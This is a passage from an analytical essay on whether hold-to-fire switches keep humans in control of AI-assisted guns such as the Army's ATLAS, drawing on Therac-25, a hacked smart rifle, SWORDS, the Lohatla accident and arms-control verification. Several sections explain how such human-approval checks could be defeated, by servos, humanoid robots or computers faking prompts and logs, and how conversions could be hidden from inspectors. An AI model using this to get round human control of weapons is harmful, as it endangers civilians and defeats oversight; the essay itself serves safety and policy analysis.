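| Proposals accepted | 98.2% | 99.5% |

The palm switch works perfectly for both gunners, yet the second gunner fires at about seven times as many civilian vehicles. Investigators could hardly tell the two apart from a log of their presses, because their acceptance rates differ by little more than one percentage point. They would also need to know which vehicles were civilian, which the army may never find out.

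Better software could make the habit harder to correct. If one proposal in 50 is wrong, a gunner who handles 20 a day will meet an error every two or three days. At one in 1,000, that becomes about every 50 days, after a long run of good advice. The total number of mistakes would still fall unless the gunner became far less careful, but the gunner would contribute less, and requiring a press would add less safety.

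To measure the bias, researchers have to separate it from justified trust. They could show one group of soldiers images with proposals, some of them false, and show a second group the same images without proposals. In an invented example, if the unaided group chose to fire at 5% of the civilian vehicles and the aided group at 25%, the proposals would account for the extra 20 percentage points. Neither the critics of ATLAS nor its engineers offered such a measurement to Breaking Defense, which instead compared the problem to Tesla drivers who stopped watching the road while Autopilot was on. That comparison makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how often a trained gunner would make the same mistake.

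Amoroso and Tamburrini write that automation bias is demonstrably worse when a person can only override decisions that a machine has already made. If so, requiring a person's approval before the shot is better than giving them a chance to veto it. This favours the palm switch, but it doesn't show that approval is good enough.

They also argue for keeping a human check even if software makes fewer mistakes overall, because machines and people tend to make different mistakes. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition software got it to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily catch. Those failures may not reflect how current software performs. The general argument still holds wherever the errors differ, but only if the person forms an opinion independently, since a gunner who copies the software's answer also copies its mistakes.

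### The ATLAS engineers' reply

The ATLAS engineers knew about automation bias and told Breaking Defense how they meant to counter it. Don Reago said they would involve the soldier at several points, so that human judgement would begin before the trigger pull. The crew could turn ATLAS off, search with their own eyes, edit its list of objects and look through the gunsight before firing.

Letting the crew add and delete objects on the software's list gives them a reason to compare its findings with their own. Keeping the software from presenting its list as complete might also help against the second kind of automation bias, in which people overlook whatever the machine has missed. But the gun works the same whether or not the crew edits the list.

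The look through the gunsight is probably the best of the four. The sight gives the crew a more detailed close-up view than any other sensor, so it can reveal things the software's sensors missed. But by the time the gunner looks, ATLAS has already marked the object as interesting and pointed a cannon at it, which may lead the gunner to expect an enemy. Even the engineers had to stop themselves from calling the objects "targets" during the interview.

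Turning the software off removes its influence completely, but the crew has to know when to do it. They might reasonably switch it off in a crowded town but would have less reason to in open country, where an unexpected error could be just as deadly for the people in a misidentified vehicle. Training crews to scan for themselves is also of limited help, since soldiers who rely on ATLAS every day may lose the habit.

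Breaking Defense compared the arrangement to existing tank controls, which let a commander swing the gun towards a target the gunner hasn't seen. Gunners already have to judge targets that somebody else has chosen, so ATLAS would not create that problem. But a gunner can ask a commander what he saw and why he thinks it is hostile. Whether the gunner could get useful answers to those questions from ATLAS depends on its interface.

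### Screens, training and time to look

Paul Scharre, a think-tank analyst and former Army Ranger, told Breaking Defense that small details of a display can encourage people to fire. He said soldiers would probably shoot when they shouldn't if ATLAS marked objects with bright red cross-hairs, or if trainers taught crews to trust the machine over their own judgement. He suggested a more cautious colour, such as yellow, and training that made clear soldiers would face a court martial for every civilian or friendly soldier they killed.

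Scharre gave these as examples of good design but cited no test of them. A yellow outline costs almost nothing, so the Army could adopt it on fairly weak evidence. The threat of a court martial is a larger change. It might make gunners look more carefully, but it could also make them hesitate to fire on a real enemy. A trial would also have to settle whether the gunner was careless or the software would have misled a reasonable person.

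The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface should show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This guards against confusion over who is in control and could, for example, keep an operator from handling a gun in the mistaken belief that its automatic mode is off. But an operator who understands the division of work can still accept every target on the screen.

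Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the machine to give reasons for a proposed target, and training to cover the situations in which the weapon is likely to fail. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the institute that published Deveraux's monograph, ranks explanations above accuracy as a basis for trust, because they let commanders assess risk and adjust their controls as conditions change. Deveraux doubts that current machine-learning systems can always provide explanations and expects the military to rely more on investigations afterwards. An explanation would also need to help the gunner find errors. A message that a truck matches an enemy model "because of its shape" might only make a wrong proposal more convincing.

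A designer could go further towards Russell's demand by making the gunner classify the object before the software reveals its own answer. The gun would fire only if the gunner called the object hostile, and a disagreement would prompt a second look. This would keep the two judgements independent, which is why two are better than one, but it would take time that the Army hoped to save. Suppose that an unaided crew needs 12 seconds for an engagement, and the gunner spends three of them looking and deciding. The Army wanted ATLAS to be at least three times as fast, which leaves at most four seconds. If the gunner still takes three, everything else, including aiming the cannon, must be done in one second.

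## Whether hardware stops the shots that software gets wrong

A palm switch should block any fire command that the software sends while nobody is squeezing the handle, however little time the gunner has to think. Safety engineers base that claim on how circuits work, and armies seem to have published almost nothing about stray fire commands that would confirm or refute it. The best evidence comes from a radiotherapy machine, a rifle with a computer in its sight, a small armed robot and an anti-aircraft gun. None of these was a computer-aimed gun with a palm switch, so each tests only part of the claim.

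### Therac-25 and the older machine that blew fuses

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct six massive overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the six patients died from the effects, although one of the three already had terminal cancer.

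The danger came from combining two treatments in one machine. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a filter absorbs so much of the beam. A turntable moves the filter into place for X-rays and out for electrons. If the strong current comes on while the turntable is in the electron position, nothing weakens the beam before it reaches the patient. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. On the Therac-25, AECL left most of the checking to software.

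In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and corrected the entry within about eight seconds. The program was still setting the machine's magnets and did not register the correction. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at its X-ray setting. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads of radiation instead of 180. The operator's screen showed an underdose, so she pressed the key to continue and the beam came on again. Three weeks later, the same error gave another patient at the clinic a fatal overdose.

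Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the problem and looked for it on his centre's Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that the students' odd ways of editing a prescription were triggering the same software error. The older machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, so Leveson and Turner considered the error just a nuisance there.

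The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways, but Borger linked the Therac-20's blown fuses to particular editing sequences. The Therac-20's independent hardware therefore very probably explains why it didn't injure anyone through this software error.

A palm switch might not have saved the patients in Tyler, because the operator wanted the beam on and would have squeezed any handle the machine required. The Therac-20's circuits worked because they monitored the beam, whereas a palm switch responds only to a hand. The nearest equivalent to those circuits on a gun is a cam on the turret that opens the firing circuit at certain angles. Bomber turrets in the Second World War used such devices to stop gunners from shooting their own aircraft's tail. A cam blocks a computer's mistakes as well as a gunner's, but it can protect only things that stay in a fixed direction from the gun, so it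 can't protect a moving bus.

The Therac-20 in Chicago had been blowing fuses ever since the centre acquired it, but apparently nobody traced this to a software error until people had died on the Therac-25, in which AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's routines. A working interlock can therefore hide the software fault it blocks. On a gun, designers could reduce this risk by recording every fire command that arrives while the palm switch is open and investigating each one as if the gun had fired.

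A different error caused the last of the six accidents, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The Therac-25's software had a rule against turning on the beam with the turntable out of position, but the program skipped the rule whenever a certain counter stood at zero. Each pass through the setup routine added one to the counter, which could go no higher than 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. The operator happened to give the "set" command when the counter was at zero, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A software limit can therefore fail even when its rule is sound, because the program doesn't always apply it.

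AECL eventually added a circuit that shut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse, independently of the software. The old shutdown needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, and the patients in Tyler received their overdoses in that time. A machine gun firing 600 rounds a minute would fire three rounds in the same time. An interlock that reacts to a dangerous output has to be much faster than one that prevents it.

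Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They did not blame the software alone. One person had written it over several years with very little documentation, and AECL was slow to follow up complaints. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion without giving a reason. Because these failings were so basic, the accidents are stronger evidence against trusting poorly tested software than against software limits in general.

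### A rifle that researchers could misdirect but not fire

Security researchers Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger provided a more direct and harsher test in 2015 by deliberately attacking a rifle's computer. They spent a year working on two TrackingPoint rifles, whose computer can delay a shot after the shooter pulls the trigger. They learned to make permanent changes to the targeting system, according to The Next Web's *Yep! Someone made a rifle that can be remotely hacked* (2015). But they could not make the rifle fire, because a mechanical system requires a finger on the trigger. Guns & Ammo described making it fire as the only thing they couldn't do.

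Lorenzetti (2015) reported in *Hackers can change this sniper rifle’s target* that hackers could alter the sight's calculations so that someone using the rifle would miss the target. The shots could land far enough away to hit a different bullseye, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Hackers Have Figured Out How to Control Smart Rifles*. Hackers could also stop the rifle from firing by disabling its firing pin, which TheBlaze (2015) described as a computer-controlled solenoid.

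The failure to fire the rifle is fairly weak evidence by itself, because two people with two rifles may have missed something. The mechanical explanation is stronger because it doesn't depend on their skill. The computer can evidently hold back a shot that the shooter has started, but it cannot start one. Engineers claim the same protection for a palm switch, and here it held against people who could change the computer's behavior far more than an accidental error would.

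John McHale, TrackingPoint's founder, promised a software update but also defended the rifle. TheBlaze quoted him as saying that the shooter has to pull the trigger and "is responsible for making sure it's pointed in a safe direction." That is a good answer to the fear that a rifle might go off in its case, but it is much less reassuring once the shooter is aiming at something, because the shooter relies on the computer for the correction that an attacker can falsify. The barrel has to turn by only about 0.11 degrees to move a shot one metre sideways at 500 metres, and no shooter would notice that.

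Someone firing a rifle at least holds the barrel, and would notice if it pointed at the wrong side of a field. On a remote weapon station, motors turn the gun and the operator judges its direction from a camera. A fault that affects both the aim and the picture could therefore produce a much larger error without the operator noticing, and the operator would still release the shot by hand.

### SWORDS moved, but nobody reported that it fired

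SWORDS was a small tracked robot armed with an M249 light machine gun and controlled by a soldier through a terminal. The American company Foster-Miller made it, and the Army developed it at Picatinny Arsenal, later one of the two centres behind ATLAS. Three went to Iraq in the summer of 2007. The following April, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that one had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers.

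The story began with remarks by Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme executive officer for ground combat systems, at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh. Popular Mechanics quoted him as saying that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", and reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield. Fahey also confirmed that the robots had never opened fire when they weren't supposed to, and nothing in those remarks suggests that one was aiming at anyone.

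Within days, Fahey corrected the claim about a withdrawal. He told Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) that SWORDS was still deployed. A Foster-Miller spokesperson, Cynthia Black, went further and called the reports of uncommanded gun movement "an urban legend". She then acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all of which she dated to before the robot's safety certification in 2006:

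- A wire came loose. The company responded by adding redundant wiring to every circuit.
- A soldered connection broke, and the company began soldering each connection twice.
- During a test on a 45-degree slope, the robot ran for two and a half hours until its motor began to overheat. It shut the motor off and slid back down the hill.

Fahey's account and Black's don't fit together well. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Magnuson reported from the same conference that technical concerns had halted the use of SWORDS and that the turret had moved without a command. He quoted Fahey as saying that "everybody lost confidence in it". A Foster-Miller executive told Magnuson that the robots were sitting in fixed positions behind sandbags because senior Army leaders had safety concerns. If Black was right, the Army was still worried in 2008 about faults that the company had fixed two years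 earlier. That is possible, but Popular Mechanics called the robot's "technical issues" a mystery in an update quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*. The same update dismissed the online rumour about the magazine's story as false.

According to all the accounts, no SWORDS robot fired without a command. But this is weak evidence that an interlock worked, because none of the officials described a stray fire command that an interlock could have blocked, and three robots behind sandbags had few chances to produce one.

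An open contact in a firing circuit does not stop a turret from turning, because the turret's motors run on a different circuit. The movement becomes deadly if it happens while a soldier is deliberately firing, since the palm switch is then holding the firing circuit closed. AECL dealt with a similar hazard on the Therac-25 by adding a foot switch that the operator had to hold down while certain parts of the machine moved. A similar switch would work on a robot's turret, but the operator would have to hold it down throughout every search for targets.

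Foster-Miller's repairs addressed wires that fail to carry current. A firing contact must instead interrupt the current, and a duplicate wire doesn't help it open. The robot slid down the slope because shutting off the motor to protect it also removed the force holding the robot in place. Cutting all power to a gun mount in an emergency could similarly let a heavy barrel swing under its own weight, unless a brake closes when the power fails.

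### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun, an Oerlikon with two 35 mm barrels, stood at the right-hand end of a line of eight spaced 20 metres apart. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports the account that Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, gave parliament four days later. The gun had stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the other crews kept firing. It then swung fully to the left, and one barrel fired a burst along the line.

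ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported early on that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch in the gun's computer. It later reported that the board of inquiry and the police had both rejected that explanation and blamed a mechanical failure. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a part broke where the "hand-motor actuator selector" lever meets the traverse gearbox. The lever apparently selects whether a hand control or a motor drives the traverse, the gun's sideways movement.

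This finding helps explain why the gun turned, but not why it fired. Whether a held switch could have helped depends partly on who was touching the controls, which Lekota did not specify in October. If a gunner was already firing at the targets when the gun swung, they would also have been holding a palm switch closed. Recoil might even have contributed to the swing, because a single barrel sits off-centre and pushes the mount round as it fires, though this is speculation. If nobody was touching the controls, an open contact could have blocked an electrical command to fire, but not a purely mechanical release.

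If a gunner had been holding such a switch and let go on seeing the gun swing, the outcome would have depended on how long the burst lasted, and the accounts conflict. Lekota described 15 to 20 shots in one-eighth of a second, which would require at least 120 shots a second from one barrel. Guns of this type fire roughly 550 rounds a minute per barrel, or about nine a second, so the number of shots or the duration must be wrong. In an early press account, repeated in Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), the gun emptied its 250-round magazine supply while an officer tried to stop it. The table assumes that a startled gunner lets go three-quarters of a second after the first shot, and that the gun stops as soon as the switch is released.

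| Version of the burst | How long it lasts | What letting go would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Lekota's duration | 0.125 seconds | Nothing, because the burst is already over |
| Lekota's 15 to 20 shots, at the normal rate for one barrel | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds | About seven shots leave the barrel, and the switch prevents the other 8 to 13 |
| 250 shots from one barrel at the normal rate | About 27 seconds | The switch prevents more than 240 shots |

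Even the middle version would have sent about seven explosive shells towards a gun crew 20 metres away. A gunner who noticed the swing and let go during it might have prevented the whole burst, but the swing may have lasted a second or two at most.

A barrier that depended on the gun's direction would have suited this accident better than one that depended on someone's hand. Lekota explained that the guns had two modes. In the electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within safety boundaries that the crew sets in advance. In the manual mode, which all eight crews were using, a clamp is supposed to keep the barrel from moving sideways. The crews were therefore relying on hardware to keep the guns in line, and the software limit that might have stopped the swing was not in use. That limit might also have failed, since a computer that steers through a gearbox may lose control of the gun when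 the gearbox connection breaks. The best protection would probably have been a separate switch on the mount that cut the firing circuit when the gun pointed outside the permitted sector, provided that the shots depended on that circuit.

Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. If those pins had sheared before the exercise, eight guns drawn at random from the 48 would have had an 87% chance of including at least one with a sheared pin. All eight guns at Lohatla had fired 500 to 800 rounds each the day before without a reported problem, so normal use was a poor test of the part. Lekota said that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had neither reported this to South Africa nor supplied the necessary maintenance instructions. The board recommended a redesign.

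### Sorting the faults

The cases fall into three groups, according to what a physical barrier could do about the fault.

| Group | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A physical barrier stops the fault | The editing error on the Therac-20 | Independent circuits kept the beam off |
| A physical barrier stops the fault | An attempt to fire the TrackingPoint rifle through its computer | The rifle did not fire without a finger on the trigger |
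| A firing barrier doesn't affect the fault | False aim on the TrackingPoint rifle | The shooter's own pull would send the bullet to the wrong place |
| A firing barrier doesn't affect the fault | Uncommanded movement of SWORDS | The robot or its gun moved, with no reported shot |
| The fault is in the hardware that should prevent harm | The broken traverse part at Lohatla | The gun left its line and killed nine people |

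If a palm switch were the only barrier, the editing error would move to the middle group, because the operator wanted the beam on. A palm switch clearly stops only one of the five faults, the attempt to fire the rifle. That limit matters for ATLAS because its software is probably much more likely to mislabel an object or misdirect the gun than to send a stray fire command.

Investigators can also mistake a software fault for a hardware fault. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure. The company improved the switch arrangement and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient at Yakima developed unexplained burns that December, the hospital's physicist ruled out an overdose partly because of this claim. Four more patients received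 overdoses after the Hamilton accident. Leveson and Turner think that a software error probably caused that accident, which would mean that AECL had repaired the wrong thing.

A barrier can also look more independent of software than it is. Looking back after 30 years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them, so a single software error could disable the backup as well.

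## Whether an interlock can be removed, and whether outsiders could tell

Safety engineers calculate the odds of events that nobody intends, such as the overdoses given by AECL's Therac-25 or the gun swinging at Lohatla. Those odds don't apply to an army's decision to remove its palm switches.

Extra barriers also protect much less against deliberate removal than against accidents. An accidental shot requires all the independent barriers to fail at once, but a technician ordered to defeat them can work through them one at a time. Adding a third barrier that fails once in a thousand times makes an accidental shot a thousand times less likely, but it only lengthens a deliberate conversion from four hours to six if each barrier takes two hours to defeat.

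### The servo and the approval step

In a 2019 Breaking Defense article, Bob Stephan promised that ATLAS could never fire without a squeeze of the palm switch. The article described ATLAS as physically incapable of pulling the trigger, but also pointed out that someone could rig a servo, a motor that moves a part to a commanded position, to press the tank gun's palm switch and trigger under the AI's control. The first description is consistent with this because it applies to ATLAS as the Army planned it, without the added motor.

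A servo can press the interlock switch in place of a person without damaging it. The contacts still open when nothing presses on them, so a technician who tested the switch would find no fault, even though a closed switch would no longer be evidence that a person was there.

Stuart Russell told Breaking Defense that the approval step "could easily be eliminated", which made ATLAS "lethal autonomy in all but name". He was almost certainly right that the step would be easy to remove. By the time the gunner squeezes the handle, software has already found the object and aimed the cannon at it, and those are the difficult parts to automate. Kongsberg's patent, in which a robot's computer sends the trigger signal, shows that at least one manufacturer has worked out how to automate firing too.

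Russell's conclusion is harder to accept. If a gun counts as autonomous because its owner could make it so in a day, then so does almost any gun with a powered mount and automatic tracking, and the word no longer separates guns that people fire from guns that fire by themselves. But his point about cost weakens the interlock as evidence of the Army's future plans, because an army that has paid for the targeting software and the powered turret would save almost nothing by leaving out autonomous firing.

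The Army's answer in 2019 was about its intentions. Don Reago said that in 30 years of work on target recognition he had talked to almost all the senior Army leaders, and that none had suggested taking the human out of the loop. Ryan McCarthy, the undersecretary, didn't foresee a change "in the near future". Both may have been sincere, but neither could speak for the people who would hold those jobs in 2026.

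Removing physical interlocks from a fleet takes time. Suppose an army has 500 armed robots, each takes six hours to convert, and 50 technicians work eight-hour days. The conversion would take seven and a half working days, whereas a signed software update could remove a software limit from the whole fleet overnight. A week's delay offers little protection, but the job also requires parts, written orders and 50 people who know they are removing the interlocks, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. An army that had prepared the parts in advance could work faster and involve fewer people.

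### The ATLAS turret without a handle

ATLAS's history suggests that an interlock can disappear without anyone deciding to defeat it. The 50 mm touchscreen turret at Aberdeen was unmanned. In October 2020, the Army let a Breaking Defense reporter aim it but not fire it. The 44 soldiers who had tried the system since August hadn't fired live ammunition either, because the Army was collecting their opinions of the interface. The touchscreen came from a separate Army project, a fire control system called ALAS-MC.

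The turret had no gunner inside, so it had no obvious place for Stephan's palm switch. The Army may have dropped the switch along with the gunner's handle, or it may have had a hold-to-run control for live firing that visitors didn't need. The reporter did have to disengage a "safety" before tapping a target. That safety was a software limit if it was an icon on the screen. If it cut the power to the gun, it was a physical interlock, though probably one that stayed disengaged until somebody reset it.

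Breaking Defense summed up the visit by writing that "a human still has to pull the trigger". The turret was operated by touchscreen, so pulling the trigger seems to have meant pressing a button.

The turret combined several independent projects, so the Army could put ATLAS on a different vehicle or connect it to a larger or smaller gun. The palm switch was part of the tank's fire controls, not ATLAS, so Stephan's promise could hold only while the Army connected ATLAS to guns that had such a switch. According to Breaking Defense, the Army intended in 2019 for the experimental turret to have the safeguards of ATLAS as well as its technology, but the palm switch is built into a handle and would be awkward to carry over to a machine without one.

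The Army wanted AI to let one soldier do the work of both commander and gunner, which would also allow one person to operate several robots remotely. But someone in charge of four armed robots can't squeeze four handles at once. A single handle could work for whichever gun is on the screen, but the other three would have to stay disabled, and a commander under attack would have a strong reason to want them enabled.

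What happened next is unclear. The Army planned to fire the gun with ATLAS within about a month of the visit and then report to senior leaders. Richard Nabors, a scientist at one of the research centres, said a decision on the project's future could come "very shortly", but the Army does not seem to have announced one. In July 2026, the newest ATLAS story listed by Breaking Defense was still the one about the October 2020 visit. This is only weak evidence that the programme ended, because the Army may have continued it quietly or moved the work into projects with other names. The Picatinny centre was still working on automated fire control in 2026.

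Stephan gave his assurance in an interview, and nothing obliged the Army to report whether it had kept that assurance. The 2020 article predicted that the Army wouldn't let the AI fire the gun unless US policy changed. As of November, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026) knew of no public evidence on whether the Pentagon had completed the policy revision ordered in June 2026.

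### Robots with hands

A humanoid robot with working fingers can operate a gun's controls without any change to the gun, whereas a servo leaves a motor and a bracket that somebody could find.

The American company Foundation promotes its humanoid robot, Phantom, for military use. According to the Portuguese news site 24notícias, summarising a Time magazine report, the robots can handle pistols and assault rifles, and tests in Ukraine have mainly involved reconnaissance and carrying supplies. In an Army Times video, *Could humanoid robots be used to fire mortars?*, a robotics company describes how humanoids might one day breach doors and fire certain weapons. Mortars are an extreme case because many have no trigger to guard. Crews fire them by dropping the bomb down the tube onto a fixed pin, so a robot would only have to let go of the bomb.

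Some pistols have a grip safety, a lever in the back of the handle that blocks firing until a hand squeezes it. Like a palm switch, the lever responds to pressure, and a robot that holds the pistol firmly enough to shoot it will press the lever too. Where robots can hold the gun, pressure on the lever is therefore not a reliable sign that a person is holding it.

LeBlanc calls using robots in combat a "moral imperative" because they would keep young soldiers out of danger and might reduce war crimes that people commit under extreme stress. His argument applies equally whether a distant operator or the robot itself fires the weapon, since neither case puts a frightened soldier within range of the enemy, so it doesn't establish which of them would fire. The tests in Ukraine don't establish this either, because a robot can scout or carry supplies without firing.

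To keep a person in control, an engineer could build an interlock into the robot, such as a relay that powers the trigger finger's motor only while an operator holds a switch. But the robot could still pull the trigger with another finger or its other hand. Cutting power to both hands would be safer, though the robot might then drop its rifle or a wounded soldier it was carrying.

The interlock could instead go in the gun, where an electrically operated block would release the trigger only on a coded message from the operator. This would work whichever finger pulled the trigger. However, modifying the gun would give up one of the robot's advantages, since 24notícias reports that the robot can use conventional weapons without complex adaptations. The block also would not stop the robot from firing an unmodified rifle it picked up.

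### Held controls that nobody is holding

Hold-to-run controls can also stop working as safeguards by accident, perhaps without anyone noticing. They protect against an operator's collapse only if the operator lets go, but the spring must be light enough for people to hold the control for hours. A foot pedal with a light spring may stay down under the weight of an unconscious operator's leg, and a palm switch may stay closed if the operator's hand remains clenched. A stiffer spring reduces this risk but tires operators, who then look for something to wedge the control with. In all these cases, the gun's electronics receive the same signal that an alert operator would send.

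Railways deal with the problem by adding a vigilance device, which prompts the driver at intervals and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. A gun could have one too. With a prompt every 30 seconds, a handle that closed under a collapsed operator would leave the gun enabled for up to about 30 seconds, long enough for a machine gun to fire 300 rounds if a stray trigger signal arrived. More frequent prompts would shorten that time but would distract the operator during an engagement.

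Vigilance devices are useful when an operator faints, but they are a poor safeguard against an owner who wants to remove the operator, because a computer that can press a switch can also answer the device's prompts.

### What an outsider can observe

An outside observer has to infer who is operating the gun from what it does. A remote-controlled robot and an autonomous one may carry the same gun, cameras, motors and antenna. They differ in where the trigger signal comes from, and the operator of a robot like Kongsberg's can change that by handing over control. Radio traffic doesn't reliably show who is firing either, because an autonomous robot may still send video to its base, and encryption hides whether an incoming message is a trigger pull or a new map. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how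 far people were involved in individual attacks. It may be hard to tell even that a robot was involved if it was a humanoid, since 24notícias reports that humanoids have a heat signature similar to a person's.

Outsiders can sometimes tell from a gun's speed that no person is approving its shots. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something that appears on a screen, before they have made any judgement about it, so a gun that repeatedly fires at new targets within a tenth of a second of their appearance is operating without a person's approval. Slower firing doesn't show that a person is involved, because a two-second delay could come from an operator or from a timer in the gun's software.

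Arms inspectors once solved a problem that looks similar. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that this worked because trained experts could check a physical measurement against an objective standard. They see nothing comparable for AI, because researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet produce evidence that experts would universally accept.

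This objection applies less to a palm switch, because the switch is a physical object. An inspector could ask the owner to send a fire command while nobody touched the handle, and measure whether any current reached the gun. The inspector wouldn't need to understand or even see the targeting software.

This result applies only to the gun inspected, on the day of the inspection. Nobody could turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 in an afternoon, but an army might be able to restore a robot's interlock in hours. Suppose an army with 500 robots has converted 25 of them. Inspectors who test 30 robots at random have about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 25, provided the army has not restored them first. If restoring each robot takes six hours of labor, 50 technicians can restore all 25 in three hours. The inspectors would therefore have to arrive with less than three hours' notice, and few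 armies would allow a rival's officers such access to their weapons.

Seals on the handle and the firing circuit would help, because a broken seal would show that someone had opened one of them since the last visit. But a servo or a humanoid robot could press the handle from outside without breaking a seal.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for arms control agreements on AI. They point to confidence-building measures, another Cold War tool, in which states reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreeing to limits. An army could, for example, invite foreign officers to try a gun and see that it won't fire with the handle released. This would be easy to arrange and might calm some fears, though it would prove nothing about guns the army didn't show them.

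### Records and chips that outsiders might trust

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has rewritten a weapon's history, but its owner decides who reads it. An army could give outsiders something to check without revealing secrets by keeping each engagement record and depositing a hash of it with an outside body on the day of the engagement. It would have to add a long random number to each record before calculating the hash, because otherwise an outsider could try likely records until one matched. If a dispute arose, the army would hand over the record and the random number, and investigators would recalculate the hash, which would not match if someone had altered the record after the deposit.

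The scheme needs an outside body that both sides trust, a rule that obliges the army to open a record when asked, and a way to detect missing records. A sealed counter on the gun could count shots by their recoil, and inspectors could compare its total with the number in the records.

Even a complete set of records can be false from the start. A computer that fires the gun could also log a squeeze of the handle that never happened. A separate sensor in the handle would make that harder, but it would also record a squeeze made by a servo, and investigators would wrongly conclude that a person had made it. Video of the operator's hands would be better evidence, but an army would have to agree to film its soldiers at work.

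Instead of checking afterwards, Blycha and colleagues want hardware to refuse unauthorised acts before they happen. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture is meant for AI systems in general, including business software, but they also describe how armed forces could use it. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The armed forces enter each weapon in a register, which ties it to them as the legally responsible party.
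2. Officers write the rules of engagement and the mission plan as legal text, paired with rules that a machine can apply.
3. A component called a legal interlock compares each act the weapon is about to take with those rules. It can allow the act, deny it or refer it to a named person.
4. A dedicated chip inside the weapon applies the rules even when there is no radio contact, and the weapon's authority ends at the limits of area, time and target type that the officers set.

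For some kinds of attack, the rules could require approval from both a commander and a legal officer. Each would control a separate interlock that supplies only part of the digital credential needed, so one compromised component couldn't authorise force. The worked example is a fictional mountain search and rescue drone whose chip blocks manoeuvres outside the mission plan while the drone is out of contact.

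A legal interlock evaluates rules, so it is a software limit that runs on its own chip, not a physical interlock like a palm switch. It is still an improvement over a rule that shares a processor with the targeting program. The designers also want an unauthorised change to the AI model to be grounds for withdrawing the weapon's authority.

The design offers less protection against the weapon's owner. The chip can stop a shot only if the firing circuit depends on it, and the owner controls the wiring. The register is supposed to be independent of whoever operates the AI, but the government that controls the army could also run the register or accredit the body that does. Allies would gain more than hostile states, which would have no connection to the system. In a joint operation, each ally's interlocks would check the agreed restrictions, and the system would record any disagreement between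 them against both sides.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled whether the registrar must also be independent of the people who run the live control system. They still need to write a threat model, a list of the attacks that the design must withstand. They name some that it should cover, such as an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records. Simulations were under way in November 2026 but had produced no published results. The team has promised a separate paper on autonomous weapons, and leaves the judgement of whether an attack is lawful to the commander and the legal officer.

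### The UN talks of 2026

Giving an outside body the right to inspect weapons or open their records would require a treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. It already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

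The GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The word "can" makes the interlock legally important. A gun with ATLAS and a working palm switch can't engage anything until somebody squeezes the handle, so it would probably fall outside the description. Adding a servo to squeeze the handle would bring it inside, although the gun might look the same from a distance.

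The experts' draft of July 2026 would have required human judgement and control, with specific measures for putting them into practice, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft would also have banned the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. States would have had to test weapons in realistic conditions and make their operation traceable.

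The ICRC praised some provisions and wanted to add two others, but none of them would let one state check another's weapons. Traceability comes closest to verification, because it could help a state reconstruct what its own weapon did.

One proposed addition does address conversion. The ICRC warned that armies and armed groups may modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, as they have done with other weapons. It asked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "designed or used" so that a person's presence triggers them. The words "or used" would make it illegal to convert a gun that left the factory with a palm switch by removing the switch later, but wouldn't help anyone discover the conversion.

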